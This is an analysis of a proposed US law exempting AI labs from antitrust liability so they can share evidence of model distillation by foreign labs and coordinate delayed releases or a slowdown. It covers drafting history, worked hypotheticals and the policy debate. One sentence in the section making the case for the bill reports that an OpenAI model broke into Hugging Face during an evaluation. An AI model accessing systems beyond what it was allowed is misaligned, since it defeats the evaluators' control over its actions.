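Secrecy protects details that could help copyists, but also makes it harder for excluded customers to sue. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff has had to state facts that make an unlawful agreement plausible before it can demand the other side's documents. If three labs closed a customer's accounts in the same week, that might not be enough, because each could have decided alone. The notice would prove that they had agreed, but the customer would not know it existed.

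The Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. If the labs then proved their good faith and exclusive purpose, the court could issue an injunction only if the Attorney General showed that their conduct was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Harm to customers would not be enough. For example, the Attorney General could not block a joint delay on the ground that it prevented only a small amount of copying and cost American businesses billions of dollars, because the bill does not require that the benefit outweigh the cost or that the labs choose the least restrictive method.

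### How the June draft differed

Latta had drafted a similar exemption five weeks earlier, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 18. Compared with that draft, the July bill gave the labs more certainty and left the government with less control.

| Provision | June 18 draft | July 23 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice of a joint limit | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of DOJ's Antitrust Division |
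| What the limits clause protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay or limit | Coordinating a delay or limit, or agreeing on one |
| How the government can intervene | Protection ends if DOJ or the FTC finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | DOJ must go to court, where the labs keep their protection if they prove their purpose, unless they are increasing security risks |
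| Theft by a covered nation | Does not mention "distilled" | Includes "distilled" |
| Harm from disrupted infrastructure | Includes harm to "national economic security" | Leaves out economic security |
| Measure of exclusive purpose | How companies use the information or assistance | What the action is for |

The agencies' power to withdraw protection would have been the best safeguard for customers in either version. DOJ or the FTC could have ended an honest but needlessly harmful agreement without first winning a lawsuit. But the labs could not have relied on protection that officials might remove at any time, and an administration could have threatened to remove it for political reasons. A better rule might let the agencies end an agreement without exposing the labs to damages for what they had already done.

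The July bill also removed the FTC, a possible skeptic, from the process. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that seek more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Although the June draft lacked the word "distilled", it already covered systematic querying to distill a model, as a form of unauthorized access. A less visible change in the July bill affects copyists outside the covered nations. Under the June draft, their copying counted only if it risked contributing to weapons, infrastructure failures, loss of oversight or self-improving AI. Under the July bill, it also counts if it creates a substantial risk that a covered nation will steal or use AI in a way that threatens national security. Labs could argue that any strong open-weight model creates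 this risk, because anyone in China can download it.

The reference to economic security would have helped labs present commercial losses as security harms, though only in cases about infrastructure. Removing it narrowed the bill slightly.

### Sharing hashed prompts from a Chinese lab

Suppose Lab A finds 300 accounts that it believes belong to a private Chinese lab, and sends hashes of the accounts' prompts to Labs B and C. The sharing clause should protect this, because the prompts are evidence of systematic querying, the labs can argue that the copying benefits China, and a hash has almost no commercial use. The labs would not need to notify DOJ.

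The protection should still apply if Lab A made an honest mistake. If the accounts turned out to belong to a French company, Lab A could show that it had shared evidence of a possible covered risk in good faith. This would be useful because labs often have to warn each other before they know who is responsible.

However, the exchange was probably lawful already, so the bill would mainly give lawyers a clearer basis for approving it quickly.

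### Refusing all Chinese-owned customers

Suppose the three labs agree to refuse to serve any company that is more than 50 percent Chinese-owned. The sharing clause would not protect this agreement because, under the bill, that clause does not permit "boycotting". The labs would instead notify DOJ under the limits clause and describe the ban as a limit on the "use" of AI.

The wording gives them a serious argument. A company that can't buy access can't use the model, and the bill's boycott language refers only to the sharing clause. Courts usually presume that Congress acts deliberately when it includes words in one provision and omits them from another, as the Supreme Court explained in *Russello v. United States* (1983). The 2015 law, by contrast, applies its boycott restriction to everything it protects.

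The customers also have good arguments. "Use" appears in a list with release, development, training and testing, which are stages in the life of an AI system, so it more naturally refers to what people do with a model, such as searching for software flaws, than to which companies may buy it. The Supreme Court also interprets antitrust exemptions narrowly. The sponsors evidently did not expect the bill to permit boycotts. A one-page summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists boycotts under "What Stays Illegal", without limiting this to information sharing. But a judge who found the bill's wording clear might give the summary little weight.

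The drafters may have limited the boycott language because a ban on boycotts could have defeated the limits clause. Any joint limited release leaves out most customers for a time.

Even if "use" covered the ban, the labs would have trouble proving its purpose. The ban would exclude a Chinese-owned furniture shop in Paris that uses Claude to answer customers' emails, but it would miss copyists who conceal their owners. Such a poor fit with the security problem is evidence of another motive. A narrower agreement to cut off a company caught using false accounts would be much more likely to qualify. The clause would at least let the labs argue about their purpose, which the Supreme Court refused to consider in the 1941 case against the designers' guild.

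Congress could settle the question by extending the boycott restriction to joint limits, with an exception for temporary limits that do not single out customers by name, nationality or ownership. It could also allow joint action against fraudulent copyists through a separate exception with its own standard of proof.

### Acting against an American start-up that distills

Suppose a Texas start-up opens a business account in its own name, trains a programming model on Claude's answers, and publishes the model's weights. This breaches its contract with Anthropic and gives all three labs a cheap competitor.

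The theft clause would apply only if the start-up worked for a covered nation. The labs could use the unauthorized-access clause by arguing that the model helps hackers develop cyberweapons, or that the Chinese military could download it. Either argument might succeed if the model were very capable, and the labs could then exchange evidence about an American competitor and perhaps try to cut it off together under the limits clause.

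The exclusive-purpose test should give the start-up real protection, because the labs would have to persuade a court that taking business from a direct competitor was no more than an insubstantial part of their aim. The labs would also struggle to identify a covered risk if the start-up had kept its model private and used it only for translation. But the start-up would have to survive without its suppliers while the case continued.

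Some investors want to make this kind of distillation easier. Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, has suggested "an American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026). Sequoia Capital, an investor with an interest in the outcome, proposes in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that the leading labs sell training rights to approved companies in the United States and allied countries. If the labs sold such rights, joint action against unlicensed start-ups would protect licensing revenue as well as security, which would weaken the labs' claim that they were acting exclusively for security.

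The bill could avoid the problem by covering other copyists only when they use stolen credentials or false identities. Individual labs could still sue an openly operating start-up for breach of contract.

### A joint limited release to delay copying

The limits clause would change the law most if the labs jointly held back new models. To keep a Chinese lab from distilling its new model, a developer might first offer the model only to trusted partners, such as banks and software companies that need to repair their systems. The Chinese lab would then have to wait for a wider release or get access through a partner.

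One lab may achieve little by delaying a model's release alone. Schnabel and Crane point out in Just Security that if several American companies have comparable models, copyists need access to only one of them. The company that released first would also win customers from those that waited. But an agreement to wait restricts output, and a court might hold it illegal per se.

A simple calculation shows both the benefit and its limit. Let *r* be the number of months before any of the labs releases its model publicly, *d* the time a Chinese lab needs to copy it, and *s* the time the Chinese lab would need to reach the same level without copying. The Chinese lab gets the capability after *r + d* months or *s* months, whichever is sooner. Suppose *d* is two months and *s* is four:

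| What the American labs do | When the Chinese lab gets the capability |
|---|---|
| All release immediately | Month 2 |
| A and B wait three months, C releases immediately | Month 2 |
| All wait two months | Month 4 |
| All wait three months | Month 4 |
| All wait a year | Month 4 |

Lab C can therefore cancel the benefit of A's and B's restraint. But even an agreement that every lab kept would delay the Chinese lab by only two months, and waiting longer would harm customers without delaying it further. If 100,000 businesses would each gain $500 a month from the new model, a three-month wait would cost them $150 million, including $50 million for a third month that adds no security.

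The labs would not know *s* in advance, and it may be short. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes how developers learn from researchers who change jobs, from gossip and from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. But a short delay could matter if the lead is small. Schnabel and Crane cite an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed-weight models in cyber capability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025.

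Limited releases have already happened without an agreement among labs. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. It did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Two weeks is too short to delay copying by much, but the episode suggests that if the government made the same request to every lab, each could comply without agreeing with competitors on who gets access.

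An agreement would also give the labs power over other industries. If they jointly chose the trusted partners, they could give one bank a tool for finding software flaws months before its competitors got it. The limits clause does not require fair or open criteria for choosing partners.

The labs would also not have to stop using the new models themselves. The essay *America First* speculates that American labs could slow public releases while continuing to advance internally, which would preserve their lead. A delay would then hurt the labs much less than their customers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for nearly the reverse in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). He would forbid a lab to use a model to build its successor until the public had used that model for at least 90 days, because public use helps developers find and correct problems. If Patel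 is right, a long joint delay could increase the danger from AI, and that is the only ground on which DOJ could stop labs that had proved their good faith.

Limited release is thus the best reason for a broad exemption and the easiest part of the bill to misuse. Limiting each agreement to two or three months would preserve most of the likely benefit. The labs would have to show DOJ what the delay had achieved before they could extend an agreement.

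### The case for the bill

In *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the sponsors argue that American labs need to share information to stop foreign labs from reproducing their models at a fraction of the cost. Google, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the bill. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supported it on the grounds that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If companies still shared little, that would show that antitrust law had not been the main obstacle.

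Schnabel and Crane, whose Law Reform Institute advised the sponsors, argue that security work must move quickly, so a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw should be able to call a counterpart at another lab without waiting for lawyers to analyze the facts. They expect small companies to benefit most, because those companies can least afford long legal reviews.

Their argument for joint limits goes beyond China. A presidential order asked developers to let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several labs might be willing to allow more time but fear losing customers to a competitor that allows only 30 days. An agreement would remove that fear. Labs could also agree to let the government test models earlier in development, as Schnabel and Crane suggested after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

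They consider abuse "highly unlikely" because companies would have to prove their purpose, control how they use information and notify DOJ of joint delays. These safeguards are fairly convincing for technical evidence but weaker for joint limits, where the notice is secret and DOJ can't object to an honest agreement on the grounds that it harms competition too much.

Antitrust specialists have been less enthusiastic about protecting joint limits. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked experts whether companies that slow or coordinate AI releases for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily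 than Congress can change a law. But guidance could not make a per se illegal agreement lawful. The experts' approach would work for evidence sharing but leave most joint delays too risky to attempt.

### What the bill leaves out

The Collaboration Act has no expiry date, so Congress would never have to review how companies had used it. But an expiry date can create uncertainty, as the 2015 law's lapses show. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by giving the act a five-year term and continuing to protect anything companies did before it ended. It could also make the sharing clause permanent and set an expiry date only for the limits clause, where the risks are greater and there is less experience to draw on.

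The bill also does not require public reporting, so Congress would not learn how many notices DOJ received, how long the joint limits lasted, or whether they slowed any copying. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, when companies notify the government of a joint research venture, the government publishes the members' names and a general description of their plans. DOJ could similarly publish each joint AI limit after removing details that would help an attacker, or at least report yearly totals.

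The bill's most serious omission is a remedy for people and companies that a joint limit wrongly excludes. The labs would not have to tell them about the agreement, give a reason or hear an appeal. The bill preserves private lawsuits only for conduct it does not exempt. If the labs mistakenly cut off the Singapore reseller but proved that they had acted in good faith and only for security, the reseller would recover nothing under antitrust law, even if it had lost its business and had never helped anyone copy a model.

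Congress could help such customers while keeping the labs' protection from treble damages. The bill could require notice and a prompt appeal, and let a court order the labs to restore access without finding bad faith. The court could also award the customer its actual losses if the labs had ignored clear evidence of a mistake. These rules would pose little risk to labs that had acted carefully, and the reseller could get its suppliers back before it went out of business.

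## The dispute over putting the exemption into the defense bill

Senators Schiff and Banks tried to pass the exemption as part of the defense bill, which Congress has enacted every year for more than six decades. A provision in that bill can become law without a separate vote. By September, however, leading AI companies were also asking for permission to slow AI development together, and antitrust officials reacted to that much larger request. The exemption has not become law.

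### What happened to the amendment

On July 13, 2026, ten days before introducing the Collaboration Act, Schiff and Banks filed a version of it as amendment SA 6561 to S. 4784, the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027. The amendment's text appears in the Congressional Record under *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), after an unrelated tribute. SA 6561 was one of 108 amendments to the bill that senators filed that day. It was ordered "to lie on the table", meaning senators could call it up later but had not yet debated it.

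SA 6561 resembled Representative Latta's June draft more than the July 23 bill. It mentioned distillation in its definition of unauthorized access but not in its clause on theft by a covered nation. It listed that theft fifth among six risks, after weapons, infrastructure, loss of oversight and self-improving AI, whereas the July 23 bill lists it first. SA 6561 had already dropped the FTC's role, so labs planning a joint delay would have notified only the Attorney General. As in the later bill, the boycott language covered information sharing but not joint delays.

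The exemption seems to have got further in private than the public record of SA 6561 shows. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported for the news site Semafor on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, before negotiations changed course. Senators settle much of the defense bill by privately agreeing on a package of amendments, so they can add or drop a provision without a public vote or explanation.

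By mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November, Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* still cited the measure as S. 4784, which is weak evidence that the two chambers had not agreed on a final text. As of December 5, there is no public sign that the exemption is in a final defense bill. Negotiators could still add it, because the final text may include provisions that neither chamber has passed. The Collaboration Act will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

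### How foreign copying became tied to a slowdown

From the start, the exemption had purposes beyond stopping foreign copying. Schnabel and Crane's Law Reform Institute developed its first proposal in 2025, before Anthropic published its evidence against Chinese labs. Latta's June draft and SA 6561 both protected joint delays as well as information sharing. In an August article in Just Security, Schnabel and Crane called distillation "a useful case study" of how antitrust fears deter cooperation, and argued that the same law could slow copying and give developers more time to test their models.

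Anthropic's interest in a slowdown became public separately. In June, Felstead wrote in Lawfare, a national security law publication, about an Anthropic essay on AI that improves AI. In the essay, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in the second week of September for a deliberate slowdown and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors coordinate it. Amodei warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. That same week, the NSA, CISA and FBI urged companies to share information about model copying.

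Amodei's request drew attention to how much the limits clause could cover. The clause protects agreements to limit the development of AI, which could include an industry-wide pause. In July it was easy to read it more narrowly, as permission to withhold a new model for a few weeks from anyone who might copy it. A senator who wanted labs to exchange hashed prompts would have to accept the limits clause too, or amend the bill.

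Slowing development also conflicts with the aim of preserving the American lead. If the labs delay only the release of new models, they can keep working while copyists wait. If they stop development, Chinese labs can catch up. Take an American lead of five months, the midpoint of Meserole's estimate, and suppose that American labs stop for six months:

- If Chinese labs continue at the same pace, they finish one month ahead.
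- If half their progress depends on copying new American models, they advance by only three months' worth, and the Americans keep a two-month lead.

Even in the second case, the pause uses up more than half the lead. The sponsors could avoid this conflict by protecting only joint limits on release and leaving a development pause to a separate bill.

Congress remained interested in the copying of AI models after talks on a broader AI safety bill stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that senators might not manage to introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election. Three weeks later, members of both parties proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would produce federal guidance on distillation. One sponsor told Johnson that distillation attacks encourage stealing over innovation.

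This sequence doesn't prove that the slowdown request caused the exemption to fail. Gold's report dates the senators' success to earlier in the year, and the negotiations may have changed course before Amodei spoke. But the officials who publicly criticized an exemption did so after his request, and they were criticizing the slowdown.

### The administration's objections

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded on September 15 that if companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He was giving a personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy. Godoy nevertheless called the remarks the first public indication of how the administration viewed the idea.

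Ferguson worried that regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Suppose Labs A, B and C agree to release one new model a year instead of four. Lab D could normally win their customers by releasing models faster. But if a new safety rule costs every developer $50 million a year, D may be unable to enter the market. The rule and the agreement might each be defensible alone, but together they would protect the three labs from competition with D and with one another.

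In August, Ferguson also described competition among model developers as healthy and pointed to their almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Ferguson saw greater risks in chips, power and construction. A joint slowdown would therefore restrict the part of the industry where Ferguson thought competition was working.

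Amodei's supporters could answer that a company sincerely worried about AI would also ask for both measures, since regulation takes years and a joint pause could start sooner, and that weekly releases are evidence of a dangerous race. These are good answers to the charge of insincerity, and the Collaboration Act would also require labs to prove their good faith. But even a sincere slowdown could protect the leading labs from new competitors, so Ferguson's warning about entry is still a reason to oppose a broad exemption. It applies much less to the sharing clause, which places no burden on new companies and would let them join the exchange.

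The companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In early October the administration called this request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily overcome.

A slowdown could protect the leaders. If a start-up is a year behind and everyone stops for a year, it is still a year behind when work resumes. Meanwhile, the leaders can keep selling their existing models without paying to train new ones. But this works only against companies that also stop. A voluntary pause would let Chinese developers and unwilling American companies catch up, so it would give the leaders little protection unless regulation held those companies back too.

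Other officials were less dismissive. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The labs could take this as an invitation to submit a specific plan. The "moat-digging" charge was about a slowdown, so it does not conflict with the White House's promise in April to help companies coordinate against copying.

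### The critics who want no exemption

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), a Washington Monthly article, calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to organize safety talks. The accusation is most plausible for information sharing, because the labs already exchange some evidence through the Frontier Model Forum and even supporters of the exemption think much of this is legal.

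But the labs' legal caution predates the current lobbying. Just Security quotes a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbor, "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would block significant cooperation between ordinary employees. A comment to the antitrust agencies by the International Center for Law & Economics mentions a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models. Antitrust concerns may have kept unreleased models out, although each lab also had an obvious reason to hide its unreleased work from a rival. The labs' fear of antitrust liability is probably genuine, which is a good reason to clarify the law but a weaker reason to exempt joint slowdowns.

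Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce polled in November also opposed an exemption. The Chamber asked only about slowdowns and coordinated releases, so the seven answers it quoted reveal little about whether labs need protection to share evidence of copying.

Two of the experts did not trust Congress to write a good exemption, warning between them that a statute might be incoherent or reflect short-term politics. One of the two also objected to weighing safety against competition, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* and warning that doing so could lead to exceptions for many other social goals. A third expert suggested that a standard-setting organization could address safety under existing law. At least one disagreed with the majority and thought that explicit coordination required an exemption or guidance.

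Supporters of the exemption reply that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or states. This reply is strong for joint slowdowns, because if courts cannot weigh safety against competition, a customer harmed by a slowdown could win a lawsuit even after DOJ had promised not to sue. The expert who cited the engineers' case preferred guidance, but that case is a reason to doubt that guidance would be enough.

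The reply is weaker for evidence sharing, because a plaintiff would have to show that an exchange of hashed prompts had harmed competition, and few would pay to bring such a case. Private lawsuits also help customers. If three labs wrongly cut off the Singapore reseller, a lawsuit may be its only way to recover the loss.

### Guidelines, review letters and research ventures

Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Miller points to several existing options that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

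On February 23, 2026, DOJ and the FTC opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines on competitor collaboration that they had withdrawn in December 2024, according to American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*. In the meantime, the agencies advised companies to review the statutes and case law themselves. A large lab can pay lawyers to do that, but a ten-person start-up may decide not to collaborate with competitors.

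RAND, the Mercatus Center and other organizations urged the agencies to address AI security. CEI, a free-market advocacy group, asked for guidance on AI safety and security collaboration, and complained that the agencies had withdrawn the old guidelines "without providing any replacement guidance". The agencies had still issued nothing on AI security by August.

The agencies could act sooner by publishing a short statement on distillation, as they did for cyberattacks in 2014. The statement would help most if it gave examples. The agencies could say they would not ordinarily challenge an exchange of hashed prompts or proxy addresses, but might challenge an exchange of resellers' discounts or a promise to refuse a customer. The labs could rely on the statement immediately, without asking permission for each exchange. But a later administration could withdraw it, and the agencies would not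 check how any particular group of labs used it.

DOJ's business review letters, like the FTC's advisory opinions, often take too long to help while a copying campaign is under way. But the labs could ask once about a permanent system, such as the neutral intermediary that adds up suspicious traffic, and then use it every day. DOJ's 2000 letter on sharing information about threats to energy companies covered a continuing program of this kind.

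The agencies can also move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests related to COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They may find this harder now. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* describes staff at both agencies as more cautious, and one of the Chamber's experts who favored review letters wished for more confidence in today's enforcers.

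Review letters offer better oversight than the Collaboration Act's secret notices. DOJ sees the plan before it starts and can ask for changes, and it normally publishes the request and its answer. A customer who lost access could then find out that the labs had an arrangement, and could still sue.

Notifying the government of a research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act is faster because labs do not need approval. They can sign a written agreement, start work, and notify DOJ and the FTC within 90 days. Unlike guidance and review letters, the Act's limits on damages also bind private plaintiffs and states. For a company that lost $20 million, damages would fall from $60 million to $20 million. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous claim may also have to pay the labs' legal fees.

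Just Security argues that notification will generally be unavailable because AI security work moves too fast for formal contracts. This is convincing when an engineer needs to call another lab about a newly discovered flaw, but less so for a joint copying detector, which would take months to build. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also already have a formal information-sharing agreement. The Act's scope is a greater problem. The Act could cover the detector and the data needed to test it, but a routine exchange of warnings might not qualify as research. A development pause almost certainly would not qualify, because the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research.

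In March, Felstead suggested in Lawfare that Congress could amend existing frameworks to add safe harbors for safety collaboration. Congress could extend this Act to exchanges of threat indicators, for example. Labs would then face at most ordinary damages, and the public would know who was taking part.

| Option | When labs could start | Protection against private lawsuits | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
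| New guidelines | When the agencies publish them | None directly, though a court may find them persuasive | No review of individual plans |
| Business review letter | After DOJ answers, often in months | None directly | DOJ reviews the plan and normally publishes its answer |
| Notified research venture | Immediately | Rule of reason and actual damages only | Public notice; private lawsuits remain possible |
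| Collaboration Act | Immediately, if Congress passes it | Complete, if labs prove good faith and exclusive purpose | Secret notice for joint limits; no notice for sharing |

Joint defenses can also be exempt from federal antitrust law if a state authorizes and actively supervises them, but other states might object to one state deciding which customers national suppliers may refuse.

Labs A, B and C could combine these options without waiting for Congress. They could build a detector as a notified research venture and ask DOJ to review a permanent system for exchanging warnings. They would still face some risk of private lawsuits and have to solve the privacy problems separately. But none of the three alternatives would reliably protect them if they delayed new models together. For that, they would need either an exemption from Congress or a government-supervised agreement under the Defense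 Production Act.
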